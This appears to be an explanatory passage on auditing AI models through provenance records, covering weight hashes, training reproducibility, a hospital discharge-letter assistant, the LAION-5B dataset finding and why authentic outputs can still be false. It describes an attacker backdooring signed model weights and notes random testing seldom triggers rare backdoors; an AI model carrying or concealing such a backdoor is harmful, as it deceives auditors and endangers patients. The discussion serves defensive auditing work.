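The discharge-letter adapter had the hash 51fa…b3d0 in September and has the same hash in October. The auditor can conclude that the file is the same, but can't tell from the hash which letters the provider trained the adapter on or whether it has a hidden flaw.

Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an attacker who takes over a company's training cluster and produces weights with a backdoor, a harmful behavior that only certain inputs trigger. The company's software signs the weights as usual, so they come with a valid record of their origin. An outsider could check ordinary software for tampering by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the hashes. But two honest training runs normally produce different weights, because small numerical differences build up over millions of steps, so a mismatch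 would not prove tampering.

A provider could train a small adapter with deterministic software on one type of chip. An auditor with the same data and equipment could then repeat the training and expect the same hash. Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible, which is fair for very large runs but too strong for a small adapter.

For larger models, they suggest confining the problem to the training step. Auditors can repeat the other steps, such as preparing the data, converting the file format and quantizing the weights, and check the results by comparing hashes. For the training step, trusted hardware could attest to the procedure, or auditors could repeat the run and test whether the two results are statistically similar. As of April 2026, neither method existed at the scale of the largest training runs.

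The software in *SLAI T-Rex* writes each training manifest as soon as a stage ends, before anyone can forget or alter the details. It also lets people register older runs afterwards, and an auditor should give those entries less weight.

People may need the training history years later. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified over 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models. Hashes of the models' weights could not have provided that link, since nobody can work out the training data from a hash.

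If the assistant passed a safety test in September, the same weights and configuration should get much the same result in October, so the hospital doesn't need to repeat the test every month. But the result is weak evidence about inputs the test left out. For example, 10,000 random test requests have only a 1 percent chance of triggering a backdoor that responds to one request in a million. Specialists who deliberately search for such triggers would provide better evidence, as would new tests whenever researchers discover another kind of attack.

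### "The letter is authentic, so it is true"

The provenance chain connects the letter to the configuration that wrote it, but nothing in it depends on whether the patient has diabetes.

A worked example in *SLAI T-Rex* illustrates how convincing a wrong answer can look. A company has to decide which of three sites to open so that it can serve three zones at the lowest cost. Each site has a fixed opening cost and a limited capacity. Three programs try to solve the problem:

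| Program | Lowest cost found |
|---|---|
| Correct | 590 |
| Omits the cost of opening sites | 315 |
| Omits the limits on capacity | 565 |

All three programs run without errors. The solver reports each answer as optimal because each is optimal for the problem its program describes. The wrong answers look better because they are cheaper. If a language model had written all three programs, each could have an equally valid provenance chain. The project therefore checks separately that a program includes every required cost and limit, and compares its answer with a reference.

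The assistant can go wrong in the same way by repeating a false source. If somebody has filed another patient's blood test under this patient's name, the approved model may summarize it accurately and produce an authentic letter with a false diagnosis.

Authenticity is still some evidence of truth. A reader who knows that a letter came from the assistant can take the assistant's error rate into account. If the run record includes the retrieved documents, the reader can also trace a statement to its source. For example, a diagnosis that agrees with a signed laboratory result deserves more trust than one that appears nowhere in the patient's file.

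A reader can check the content of some outputs without knowing who wrote it. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof or run a program against a set of tests. Checking a diagnosis, however, requires evidence from the patient, so a clinician would have to confirm that the blood tests on file belong to that patient and repeat them if there is any doubt.
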